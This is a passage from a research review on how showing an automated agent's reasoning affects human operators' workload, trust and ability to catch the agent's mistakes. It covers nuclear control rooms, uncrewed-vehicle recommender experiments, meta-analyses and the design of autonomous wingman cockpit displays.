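Where the operator has to look may explain the difference. Suppose a tank is losing water. If the display shows the controller's target and current action beside the drawing of the valve, an operator who checks the tank can see in one place that the water is falling while the controller is trying to raise it. If the same information is on the agent's own display, the operator has to look at both displays, remember one while reading the other, and work out which of the agent's many activities concerns this tank. Reading the agent's display also takes the operator's attention away from the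 plant, where the signs of trouble first appear.

However, the integrated displays came with simple automation and the separate ones with a complicated agent, so the type of automation may account for some of the difference. An agent that coordinates a whole plant is harder to explain on any display, and it might also inspire more confidence, so that operators check it less. A fair test of the information's position would present the same agent's reasons on both kinds of display, with the same wording and amount of detail.

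Even so, the results are a serious problem for generalising from students to professionals. These operators knew their control room well, so they might be expected to know where to look on crowded displays, but their detection was still poorer when they had a separate source of information about the agent.

### What this implies for a wingman display

An autonomous wingman is more like the plant-wide agent than a valve controller because it pursues a goal through many coordinated actions. A simple way to add transparency to an existing cockpit would be a panel or page that lists what the wingman is doing and why. The nuclear experiments give reason to avoid this design, because the pilot could become better informed about the wingman but slower to notice an enemy aircraft.

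The wingman's reasons can instead go on the tactical map, where the pilot already looks for aircraft and threats. In the invented radar attack, a circle around the missile battery shows why the route bends where it does. On a separate panel, the line "B avoiding missile battery, report 40 min old" gives the same reason, but the pilot must find both B and the battery on the map and connect the two. With four wingmen, the pilot would also have to pick the right line from the list.

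The results for the squad robot's display weakly support the same conclusion. Students valued the zones on the map when those were the only addition, and they ignored the icons of predicted condition, which were shown apart from the vehicle and the terrain. But when the display also added other features, most students with the fullest version did not mention the zones, even though these were part of the map. If a tactical map shows too much of the wingman's reasoning, that information starts to hide the threats.

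Some information has no natural place on a map, such as how much freedom the wingman currently has or how likely its plan is to succeed. A designer could add this information to the wingman's symbol, but the pilot would then have to learn a more complicated symbol. For example, the symbol's outline could change shape when the aircraft takes over a decision, which would at least show the change where the pilot is likely to see it.

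Unlike a separate panel, an integrated display may lead the pilot to mistake the wingman's assumptions for confirmed facts, such as when the wingman's software draws a missile battery on the pilot's own map. In the convoy experiment, participants could catch RoboLeader's mistakes because the commander's messages came from a different source. A map that blends the agent's assumptions with reports from elsewhere could remove that check. The wingman's assumptions therefore need a distinct mark, such as a broken outline with the age of the report. Pilots also need training in how to use that age, which Wright's participants did not get.

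An experimenter comparing the two designs would have to measure more than the pilots' decisions about the wingman. The drawbacks in these experiments tended to appear elsewhere, when participants missed threats on camera and operators failed to detect plant problems. A trial of a wingman display would need threats that are unrelated to the wingman and appear when the pilot has a reason to be looking at the wingman's explanations.

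## Laboratory experiments with time limits, higher stakes and second tasks

The convoy simulation paused while participants decided. Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and others at the University of Western Australia have instead set a time limit for each decision. They use the vehicle task from the 2024 experiment on confidence labels, and some versions raise the stakes, add work or change how often the agent is right. The shared task makes these experiments easy to compare, but much of this evidence comes from one research group and covers one kind of decision, made mostly by students.

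### One mission, step by step

As in the confidence-label experiment, participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, discoverability and fuel consumption. Each vehicle has a separate score for each of the three, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score counts on a given mission. A symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of its scores by a stated amount, and participants should ignore symbols elsewhere on the map. The researchers call the agent the Recommender.

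The figures in this example are invented.

| Score | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 32, or 42 with the storm on its path | 38 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 44 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 50 | 45 |

Without the storm, Vehicle 1 is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90 per cent of the weight. The storm adds ten to Vehicle 1's time, so Vehicle 2 is then better on time and fuel, which together carry 55 per cent of the weight, and is the right choice. A Recommender that does not account for the storm will still propose Vehicle 1.

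With the plain display, the participant has to find the storm, do the addition, compare three pairs of numbers and add up the weights. The full display does the arithmetic, draws a pair of bars for each score and puts a green outline around the better bar. To check the advice, the participant only has to compare the symbols above the bars with those on the map. In this example, the storm symbol would be missing above the bars.

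But a participant can also skip that comparison and look only at the green outlines, which nearly always agree with the advice because they come from the same calculation and share its mistakes. This may be why the full display in the confidence-label experiment helped people accept good advice but hardly helped them reject bad advice.

The table below gives effect sizes for that experiment, by Tatasciore and colleagues, and for the reliability experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and colleagues. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains, excluding variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

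| Measure | Plain to full display, 25 s limit, 131 people | Partial eta squared | Medium to full display, 60 s limit, 193 people | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 to 0.73 | Not significant | No significant change | – |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 to 2.15 | 0.16 | Not reported | – |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 to 10.7 s | 0.09 | 18.0 to 13.5 s | 0.15 |
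| Workload | 4.5 to 4.2 (of 10) | 0.07 | 57.6 to 53.0 (of 100) | 0.02 |
| Usability (of 100) | 57.6 to 61.1 | 0.05 | 60.3 to 64.8 | 0.02 |

The medium display already showed which vehicle the agent rated better on each score, so the second experiment tested only the value of showing how the agent arrived at the scores. Its participants also had to say whether the agent's information was accurate, and they scored a hit only if they got this right too. Effect sizes in the two experiments are not strictly comparable because each person used both displays in the first and only one in the second.

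The fuller display saved time in both experiments. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the 4.5 seconds saved in theirs to icons and graphs, because experiments that found slower decisions or no reduction in workload had typically presented the information as text. If they are right, designers who want to help hurried pilots should consider how the information is presented as much as the level of transparency.

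### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested the effect of having less time to read. Participants saw a display with low or high transparency and decided after 25 or 12 seconds whether to accept the Recommender's advice.

With the shorter limit of 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. High transparency made them more accurate and raised their ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harmful effects of the shorter limit. According to the group's later papers, the gain in accuracy again came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and high transparency again made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

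Invented accuracy figures show what was at issue.

| Possible result | 25 s, plain | 25 s, full | 12 s, plain | 12 s, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full display protects against hurry | 80% | 85% | 72% | 84% |
| The two effects add up | 80% | 85% | 72% | 77% |
| The full display becomes a burden | 80% | 85% | 72% | 69% |

The result was closest to the second pattern. The first had seemed possible because the full display spares people the arithmetic, and the third because it might add clutter. At 12 seconds, showing the agent's reasoning and projections still seems to have helped, but hurried participants with the full display did worse than unhurried participants with the same display. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. Hurried participants may not have got through all the evidence on the screen.

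Many people may need more than 12 seconds to make a correct decision. In the confidence-label experiment, correct decisions took less than 12 seconds on average with either display, with a standard deviation of about three seconds between people. If people's averages followed a normal curve, roughly a third of those using the full display and nearly half of those using the plain one averaged more than 12 seconds, and only about one in 20 averaged under five seconds with the full display. These were not the people who faced the time limit, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 12-second limit did harm even though many people could have met it on an average mission.

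Tatasciore and Loft fixed the decision time, so their experiment measured only how well people chose in that time. It cannot show whether the full display would have let people finish sooner.

### Why hurry might favour the agent's mistakes

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review how time pressure affects people who work with software agents. Their attention narrows to the most noticeable cues, they rely more on rules of thumb, and they have fewer opportunities to combine information from several places. In the vehicle task, the recommendation is probably the most noticeable cue, and catching a mistake requires combining information from the map and the graph.

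The review also refers to evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Time pressure may lower the threshold. In one common version, the evidence moves unsteadily between two boundaries, one for accepting and one for rejecting. Correct advice tends to push it towards acceptance and wrong advice towards rejection. The chance that the person accepts is

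P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

where *a* is the distance between the boundaries, *z* is the distance from the rejection boundary to the starting point, and *v* is the strength and direction of the evidence, measured against random noise of size 1.

In this hypothetical example, the drift rate *v* is 0.5 for correct advice and −0.5 for wrong advice. Seeing any recommendation moves the starting point half a unit towards acceptance, and time pressure halves the distance between the boundaries.

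| Situation | Distance between boundaries (a) | Starting point (z) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 4 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Little time | 2 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The hurried person still accepts nine-tenths of the good advice but now catches fewer than half of the agent's mistakes. An initial lean toward accepting the advice has more effect when the person decides on less evidence. The numbers are invented and the initial lean is an assumption, so this is a possible mechanism, not a finding about these students.

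The model helps to separate two effects of a transparency display. A visibly missing storm symbol strengthens the evidence against wrong advice if someone looks for it. A row of green outlines that repeats the agent's conclusion mostly moves the starting point toward acceptance. Both make people accept more good advice, but the outlines also make them accept more bad advice, especially when the time limit is shorter.

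Neerincx and colleagues add that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well under uncertainty, so time pressure may hurt a trained pilot's performance less than a student's.

### When following the agent is the right thing to do

Agreeing with automation more often under time pressure can improve performance. In 2009, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore the recommendations of highly reliable automation and did worse than the automation alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the automation or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes that work and a follow-up in which the researchers varied time pressure and the difficulty of a search task. The benefit of time pressure was smaller when the target was easy to find.

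Following automation helps when the automation is right more often than the person would be in the same time. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time. People gain a great deal by following it when a target is so well hidden that they would find it only 70 per cent of the time, but lose a little when the target is obvious enough that they would find it 98 per cent of the time.

The vehicle task looks different from the search tasks because its Recommender is weaker. In the confidence-label experiment, the Recommender was right less often than the students were when they practised alone, so accepting every recommendation would have made their decisions worse. But a student with three seconds might do little better than guessing, and then accepting every recommendation would be an improvement. For very short decisions, a transparency display therefore has to lead to better decisions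 than both the plain display and accepting every recommendation without looking.

The comparison also depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right, *W* the loss from accepting a wrong plan and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one. With no time to check anything, accepting costs (1 − p)W on average and rejecting costs pR. Accepting is better when

p > W / (W + R)

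If accepting a wrong plan is as bad as rejecting a right one, accepting the agent's plan is the better choice when the agent is right more than half the time. If accepting a wrong plan is 19 times as bad, the agent has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Plans from an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time should therefore be accepted automatically in the first case and refused automatically in the second.

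Pilots could learn a default of this kind before a flight, so using it would take no reading time. The weak point is *p*, which has to be the agent's reliability in the current situation. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be wrong much more often when the enemy is jamming its sensors.

### Money at stake

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants again chose vehicles with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong, and two groups saw different levels of transparency. Participants could check the advice with a calculator but paid a financial penalty for doing so.

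When more was at stake, people used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display did not improve the accuracy of participants' decisions or change their workload, but it reduced their calculator use and eliminated the extra time they took on high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues reasonably count this as a benefit, because participants reached the same accuracy with less checking and, on risky decisions, in less time. That would help a pilot who has ten seconds to decide, but less checking would be harmful if the agent made errors that its own display could not reveal. A calculator provides a separate check on the agent, whereas a graph of the agent's reasoning must itself be checked. In this experiment, higher stakes made participants better at catching errors, but the extra information did not.

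The effect of stakes has not been reliable. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 73 students that used the same kind of incentive. Each mission was labelled "Low" or "High" risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission took more off the student's bonus, which could reach 30 Australian dollars. Students had six seconds to look over the mission and then up to 24 seconds to decide. The label did not affect their accuracy or how long they took, and when they could choose between the two displays, they did not ask for the fuller one more often on high-risk missions.

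The researchers doubt that the students simply felt no risk, because the same method had worked in 2021. The difference may be that the 2021 participants could act on their caution by paying for a calculator check, while the 2025 participants could only look harder at the same screen before time ran out. A pilot who learns that a decision is dangerous is in a similar position to the 2025 participants unless the cockpit offers a quick way to check it.

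### A second task

Pilots who supervise a wingman are also flying. In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft examined whether transparency still helps people who must do other tasks at the same time without help from automation. They found that high transparency improved sensitivity, mainly because participants accepted more good advice, and made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. It did not change decision times or workload, or raise trust or usability. The 2025 paper adds that transparency did not make up for the negative effects of the extra tasks.

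The shorter time limit produced the same pattern, perhaps because a second task also leaves people less time to check the advice. A pilot who has ten seconds to answer a wingman but needs five of them for flying effectively has a five-second limit.

Confidence labels might be more useful to people who also have a second task. The labels brought no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment, where participants had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues point to experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and co-workers with graded alarms, which might report "ok", "potentially too high" or "too high" instead of yes or no. These alarms helped people who were also busy with another task. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded certainty when participants had no second task. People with no time to check the reasons for advice may benefit more from a one-word signal of how far to trust it. This matters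 for cockpits, but it remains a suggestion because none of these comparisons varied the second task and the signal together.

### An agent that is nearly always right

In Gegoff's reliability experiment, the agent gave accurate information and correct advice on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Participants were told its reliability only in words, as "reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but not perfect. Trust was higher for the more reliable agent (3.1 out of 5, against 2.3) and did not differ between the displays, as it should if people were judging the agent rather than how polished its interface looked.

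The full display did little to help participants reject the stronger agent's wrong plans. Participants rejected 65 per cent of these plans with the full display and 67 per cent with the medium display. With the full display, they rejected 76 per cent of the weaker agent's wrong plans.

The evidence for this drop is not strong. The drop appeared in a planned comparison, but the overall test of whether reliability mattered more with one display than with the other was not significant. The stronger agent also made few errors to catch. It gave wrong information on at most 12 of the 120 missions, and its plan was still right on some of those, so each person's rate depends on a few decisions.

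Time pressure cannot explain why participants accepted about a third of the stronger agent's wrong plans. They had 60 seconds for each mission and took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with the full display, so they had time to check the agent's graph against the map several times. They may have looked less closely at the reasons given by a reliable agent, but this is unproven. Gegoff and colleagues had no record of where participants looked and could not rule out that they had read the information without understanding it.

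In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, along with an instruction to take their time and look carefully at the display. Higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability, as in the earlier experiments. The feedback did not improve accuracy or strengthen the effect of transparency. A pilot with only a few seconds would not have time to follow such an instruction anyway.

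If the recommendation stops people from checking, a designer might leave it out and show only the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Without a recommendation, participants seemed to examine the additional information more closely, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate. On this evidence, a hurried pilot would decide more slowly and less accurately without the advice, even when paying closer attention to the display.

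### Learning to read quickly

Most of these participants had under an hour of training. A second experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025 gives some idea of the effect of practice. In it, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions, with a limit of 30 seconds per mission, and the order of the displays varied between students.

People who began with the full display did no better in their first block than people who began with the plain one. By the third block, those using the full display had a higher hit rate and better sensitivity, and they decided faster. These differences were between 0.60 and 0.66 standard deviations, a medium effect by convention. Each comparison was between separate groups, with only about 60 people in total. Still, the extra information seems to have helped little until people had learned where to look.

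The 2025 experiment with risk labels also suggests this. The plain and full displays alternated unpredictably within one long block, and the full display raised the hit rate but not sensitivity. The researchers suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that constant switching kept participants from settling on a way of reading the information. They also mention unpublished data in which people who were better at controlling their attention gained more from transparency.

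Both findings allow some optimism about pilots, who practise far longer than students and whom air forces select partly for abilities like these. However, they do not suggest that practice will solve the problem of people accepting bad advice. The full display did not significantly raise the correct rejection rate in any of the 2025 experiments, and the group's pooled analysis of its experiments with the task found no improvement either.

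### From twelve seconds to air combat

How long a pilot has depends on distance and speed. The table below assumes that aircraft fly at 250 metres per second (about 900 kilometres per hour) and make level 7 g turns at constant speed. The rate of turn is g√(n² − 1)/v, with n = 7, or about 16 degrees per second.

| Time | Where the researchers used it | Distance one aircraft flies | Distance two aircraft close head-on | Turn at 7 g |
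|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Reliability experiment | 15 km | 30 km | More than two and a half circles |
| 25 s | Confidence labels; longer limit in the time pressure experiment | 6.3 km | 12.5 km | Just over one circle |
| 12 s | Shorter limit in the time pressure experiment | 3 km | 6 km | About half a circle |
| 3 s | None of these | 0.75 km | 1.5 km | 47 degrees |

Two aircraft that start 60 kilometres apart and fly straight at each other take two minutes to meet. A pilot at that distance who has to approve a wingman's search area, or choose which aircraft to send, could well have 12 or 25 seconds to decide, so the time limits in the Australian experiments are at least roughly realistic. They are too long for close range, where a wingman can reverse its course in 12 seconds. A pilot who took that long to judge a sharp turn would be judging one that was already over. To stop the turn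 before it reaches 45 degrees, the pilot has three seconds to notice it, understand it and give the order.

The full display's advantage has to shrink to zero somewhere below 12 seconds, because someone with no time to look gets nothing from either display. It could also become a disadvantage at some short time limits, if finding the one item that matters on a fuller screen takes longer than the decision allows. Two time limits are too few to show where the advantage ends. Finding that point would require testing the same displays at, say, 12, 8, 5 and 3 seconds with people who already know them well, and comparing the results with accepting every plan unread.

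## What the reviews and pooled analyses show

The laboratory experiments got different results on how seeing more of an agent's reasoning affects people's response time, trust and ability to catch the agent's mistakes. Some of these differences can arise by chance when samples are small, so several researchers have tried to assess many experiments together.

### Seventeen studies, sorted by task

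*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* is a 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work, published between January 2000 and early January 2021. They kept 17 of 1,575 papers, the oldest from 2014, the year of the Army report. Eight of the 17 used the SAT levels to design their displays.

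Fifty-three per cent of the studies had a military setting, mostly drones or support for ground troops. Twelve (71 per cent) tested people with no expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Only four tested experts, and two of those used car drivers in studies of self-driving vehicles. The other two used licensed nuclear operators and airline pilots. The pilots played ground staff finding alternative landing sites for aircraft. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

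The reviewers grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | Three studies found better acceptance of good proposals and rejection of bad ones, and one found no effect; response times went both ways | No change | Only one study measured it, with contrasting results |
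| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better, except with the plant-wide nuclear agent and a simple robot | Mostly lower; higher with the simple robot | Better or unchanged |
| Only watch the agent | 6 | Only one study measured it and found no effect | Longer looks at the display in one study, lower workload in another, otherwise no change | Better in one study, otherwise mostly unchanged |

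Van de Merwe and colleagues see a promising effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. They find the effect unclear when people only monitor the agent. A pilot with an autonomous wingman does all three but spends much of the flight monitoring, for which there is hardly any performance data.

They also report that no study found a decline in decision accuracy. But accuracy alone can hide a fall in correct rejections, like the one in Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment.

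### Two studies in which workload rose

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency raised workload. In one, eye tracking showed that people monitoring the squad robot fixed their eyes on the display for longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, which is probably Guznov and Lyons's experiment with a robot that gave written explanations, NASA-TLX ratings rose, mainly on the physical demand scale. The experimenters thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

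The count of two out of 17 is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines very different measures. Only two studies in the review measured how long people's eyes rested on the display, the measure that matters most to a pilot, who has to look elsewhere, and one of them found a significant change. Another study used two workload questionnaires but did not report the results.

Small experiments also miss real effects. If a fuller display raises workload by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 20 people per display, the size of the Army's convoy experiments, has about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 64 people per display for a four-in-five chance. A series of "no change" results is therefore nearly as consistent with a modest increase in workload as with no increase.

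Some studies did find lower workload, including two of the nuclear experiments and two on supervising drones that reported their own capabilities. The effect of transparency on workload probably differs between displays, rather than always being an increase that the experiments were too small to detect.

### Why the review has no average

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments into one estimate. The experiments have to be on a common scale first, and for a comparison of two displays the usual one is Cohen's d:

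d = (average with the fuller display − average with the plainer one) / standard deviation

Calculating a standardized effect size requires the standard deviation, because a gain of eight percentage points in the hit rate is large if people typically differ by five points and small if they differ by 40. Some of the 17 papers reported all the figures needed for this calculation, and others reported few or none. Van de Merwe and colleagues say that these gaps ruled out a more rigorous quantitative comparison, so they recorded only whether each measure went up, went down or stayed the same.

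Counting only the direction of each result gives a study of 10 people the same weight as one of 176, and a tiny gain the same weight as a huge one. Results can also depend on the measure. In one study of mission planning for a helicopter that worked with drones, situation awareness improved on SAGAT's test questions but not on SART's self-ratings.

Complete statistics would still not have shown which layer of information does the work, because all 17 studies added information in cumulative steps.

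### Earlier reviews and two meta-analyses

Two narrative reviews appeared in 2020. Each covered five experiments, and two of the experiments were in both reviews. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent. They also found possible evidence of better awareness and of higher workload, which one study had detected by measuring people's pupils. More transparency did not consistently improve performance. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson compared four transparency models and concluded that attempts to validate them were largely incomplete or inconclusive. Experiments based on the same model, in similar settings, had produced inconsistent results.

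Bhaskara had reached much the same view in the 2017 defence review. In its five sets of experiments, showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the fullest display did not always do best. Only one set measured situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes but not when it also showed uncertainty. This makes it hard to state a general rule about uncertainty, because uncertainty information seemed to be what helped Mercado's students reject bad plans. However, a display could improve awareness of a robot without improving judgement of its advice, or the reverse.

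In 2023 Sargent and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, of 81 studies. Later experimenters cite it, along with van de Merwe's review, for the view that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without taking more time or effort. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, calls the meta-analysis's statistical claims about performance, workload, trust and awareness "partial" and says it does not specify a basis for its comparisons. Rajabiyazdi was presenting a rival analysis and had some reason to stress the weaknesses of others, but the objection is serious. In the Army's first convoy experiment, adding the reason helped and adding the report's age undid much of the benefit, so an average over both steps would not describe the effect of either one.

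Rajabiyazdi's doctoral meta-analysis at the University of Toronto started with about 1,300 articles and ended with 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. It grouped comparisons by whether the fuller display added one type of information, two, or more than two. For example, a display that shows the agent's status and reasons adds one type to a display that shows only its status. The meta-analysis comes closer than any other review to measuring what one layer contributes, although the added type still varied between experiments.

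Strict selection left few studies to pool. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports that one of the results, based on ten studies, does not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. The studies were grouped into three bands by participants' skill, and eight of the ten fell into the same band, so the analysis could show little about whether experts benefit more or less than novices.

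An average is also the wrong figure for someone about to build a display. Rajabiyazdi distinguishes it from the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new system would probably fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here M is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ is how much the true effect varies between systems, and t depends on the number of studies. In an invented example, ten studies give an average effect of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2 and a τ of 0.5. The true average probably lies between −0.1 and 0.7, but the effect in a new system could lie anywhere from −0.9 to 1.5, from serious harm to a very large benefit. More studies would narrow the first range but do little to narrow the second, which comes mostly from real differences between displays and tasks.

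Rajabiyazdi concluded that there was little evidence that transparency is a generalisable principle. According to the talk, many papers reported too little to be usable, and the analysis did not yet cover trust, workload or awareness. It also had not yet been checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones. Such a check would be unlikely to strengthen the case for transparency, since publication bias usually inflates an average.

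### Six experiments with one task

Pooling is better justified when the experiments share a task and a pair of displays. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) combined six of their group's experiments, two of them new, on choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. All six compared the plain display (roughly Level 1) with the full one (roughly all three levels).

The researchers pooled the experiments because the overall test for sensitivity was not significant in either of the two new ones, though all four earlier ones had found an improvement. The new experiments were mainly about letting people choose their own display. The researchers averaged the difference between the two displays across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between experiments.

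| Measure | Full display compared with plain | Experiments pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher | 6 |
| Correct rejection rate | No reliable change | 6 |
| Sensitivity | Higher | 6 |
| Tendency to agree with the agent | Stronger | 6 |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter | 5 |
| Workload | Lower | 5 |
| Trust and usability | Higher | 5 |

The decision-time results exclude the time-pressure experiment because the experimenters fixed those times. The last two rows exclude one of the new experiments because it mixed the two displays in a single block, so participants could not rate them separately.

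This is the clearest evidence yet that a well-drawn full display need not slow people down or burden them. People accepted more good advice but still accepted about as much bad advice as before.

The table's improvement in sensitivity and worsening in bias are largely one finding, because both measures are calculated from the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. If the correct rejection rate stays the same and the hit rate rises, d′ must rise and c must become more negative by half as much. Sensitivity can therefore improve without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. In the new experiment with mixed displays, the hit rate rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, while the correct rejection rate was, if anything, slightly lower with the full display.

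Tatasciore and colleagues connect the pattern with automation bias, in which people use an aid's advice as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking for themselves. They also note that people are generally inefficient at combining an aid's advice with what they can see in the task.

In the two new experiments, each person saw 50 missions per display, and the agent was wrong on only ten of them. If someone would catch 70 per cent of its mistakes in the long run, chance alone will typically move their score on ten mistakes by about 14 points. For a hit rate of 90 per cent, measured on the other 40 missions, chance typically moves the score by about five points. Pooling several hundred students reduces this noise a good deal, but the analysis could still have missed a small improvement in rejections. An improvement as large as the 14 points that Mercado's students gained when they saw uncertainty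 is much harder to reconcile with the pooled null result.

The average also depends on which experiments were pooled. Two 2021 experiments on related tasks do not seem to be included. In Loft and colleagues' experiment with financial stakes, transparency did not make decisions more accurate, and in Bhaskara's it reduced sensitivity. Neither can be among the four earlier experiments in the pool, since all of those found higher sensitivity. Leaving them out is defensible, because the researchers pooled only studies with the same or a very similar task. They also included their own two disappointing results, and they say that an analysis which counts only the successes would mislead designers. Still, the average covers only one version of one task, performed by students with under an hour of training, and it would probably have been less favourable with the two 2021 experiments included.

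### A hundred recommendations

The figures in this example are made up, but they follow the pattern in the pooled analysis. An agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. With the plain display, people accept 80 per cent of the correct recommendations (the hit rate) and reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones (the correct rejection rate), so they make 64 + 12 = 76 right decisions. With the full display, the hit rate rises to 88 per cent and the correct rejection rate stays at 60 per cent, so they make 70.4 + 12 = 82.4 right decisions.

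Accuracy rises from 76 to 82.4 per cent and sensitivity from 1.1 to 1.4, but people accept eight wrong plans with either display. The share of accepted plans that are wrong barely falls, from 11 per cent (8 of 72) to 10 per cent (8 of 78.4).

The next table adds three comparisons: a hypothetical display that only helps people catch mistakes, a pilot who accepts every plan, and a pilot who rejects every plan. The last two columns show the total losses when rejecting a correct plan counts as a loss of one unit and accepting a wrong plan counts as a loss of either one unit or 19.

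| Display or habit | Correct plans accepted (of 80) | Wrong plans accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | Loss if a wrong plan costs 1 | Loss if a wrong plan costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 64 | 8 | 76 | 24 | 168 |
| Full display | 70.4 | 8 | 82.4 | 17.6 | 161.6 |
| Display that only helps catch mistakes | 64 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 92 |
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 380 |
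| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

When the two errors are weighted equally, the full display is the best of the five and reduces the loss by more than a quarter. When a wrong plan is weighted 19 times as heavily as the other error, the full display reduces the loss by only 4 per cent. The imagined display then does far better even though it produces fewer right decisions, so a designer who compared the two on accuracy would pick the worse one.

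In the last column, refusing everything does the least harm, so the pilot would be better off without this agent. The plain display is better than refusing everything only if accepting a wrong plan does less than eight times as much harm as a needless refusal. The limit is 8.8 times with the full display and 16 times with the imagined one. This assumes that a pilot who refuses has a safe alternative, such as keeping the wingman in formation.

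If accepting a wrong plan is fatal, no realistic amount of time or good plans saved can make up for it, so the most important figure is the number of wrong plans that pilots accept. In the example, each recommendation has an 8 per cent chance of being a wrong plan that the pilot accepts, with either the full or the plain display. Over ten recommendations, the chance that the pilot accepts at least one wrong plan is 57 per cent.

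A more reliable agent would help more than the fuller display does. If the agent were right 99 times in 100 and people caught 60 per cent of its mistakes, only four wrong plans in 1,000 recommendations would get through. It is doubtful that people would catch that many, though, because the students in Gegoff's experiment seemed to catch fewer of the more reliable agent's mistakes.

Rejecting correct advice can be the fatal error, as when an agent tells the pilot to turn away from a missile. A needless turn may lose the pilot little more than position and fuel. At the rates in the example, pilots reject 16 correct warnings with the plain display and 9.6 with the full display. For warnings like these, the gain in the pooled analysis is the one a pilot needs, provided the pilot has time to look at the display.

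## Simulator studies with pilots, helicopter crews and automated wingmen

The students in the pooled experiments accepted more good advice when they saw an agent's reasoning, but they did not catch more of its mistakes. They also did not have to fly an aircraft during the task. Simulator studies are closer to cockpit conditions, and several used professional pilots. Most of these studies had fewer than 30 participants because pilots are hard to recruit.

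A study can show whether information improves a pilot's reliance on an agent only if it compares displays and includes some wrong advice from the agent. Hardly any of the cockpit studies do both.

### Airline pilots choosing landing sites

In 2016 Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested explanations from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that recommends an airport and runway to a crew in an emergency. Commercial pilots read simulated recommendations in a simple set-up rather than a full cockpit. Some recommendations came alone, some with the chance of a successful landing, and some with both that chance and the reasons for the recommendation. The pilots trusted the planner most when they saw the reasons.

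In the same year, Garrett Sadler and colleagues tested a related planner with 12 airline pilots. The pilots played ground staff in this study, which van de Merwe's review included. In six scenarios, they had to find new destinations for several aircraft at once under time pressure. The simplest display showed the recommended airport and runway, with basic facts about the weather and the runways. The second display added a rating of how risky the option was, and the third added the reasons for the rating.

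In the Army's terms, the risk rating is a rough form of Level 3, because it concerns how the landing is likely to turn out. The second display was therefore close to the combination of Levels 1 and 3 that Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions, which the Army's own experiments did not include. As the displays showed more, pilots' trust rose, they accepted the planner's choice more often, and they became less likely to verify the recommendation or look through the alternatives. They checked more when the risk was high. These are trends across all three displays, so they do not show how much effect the risk rating had without the reasons.

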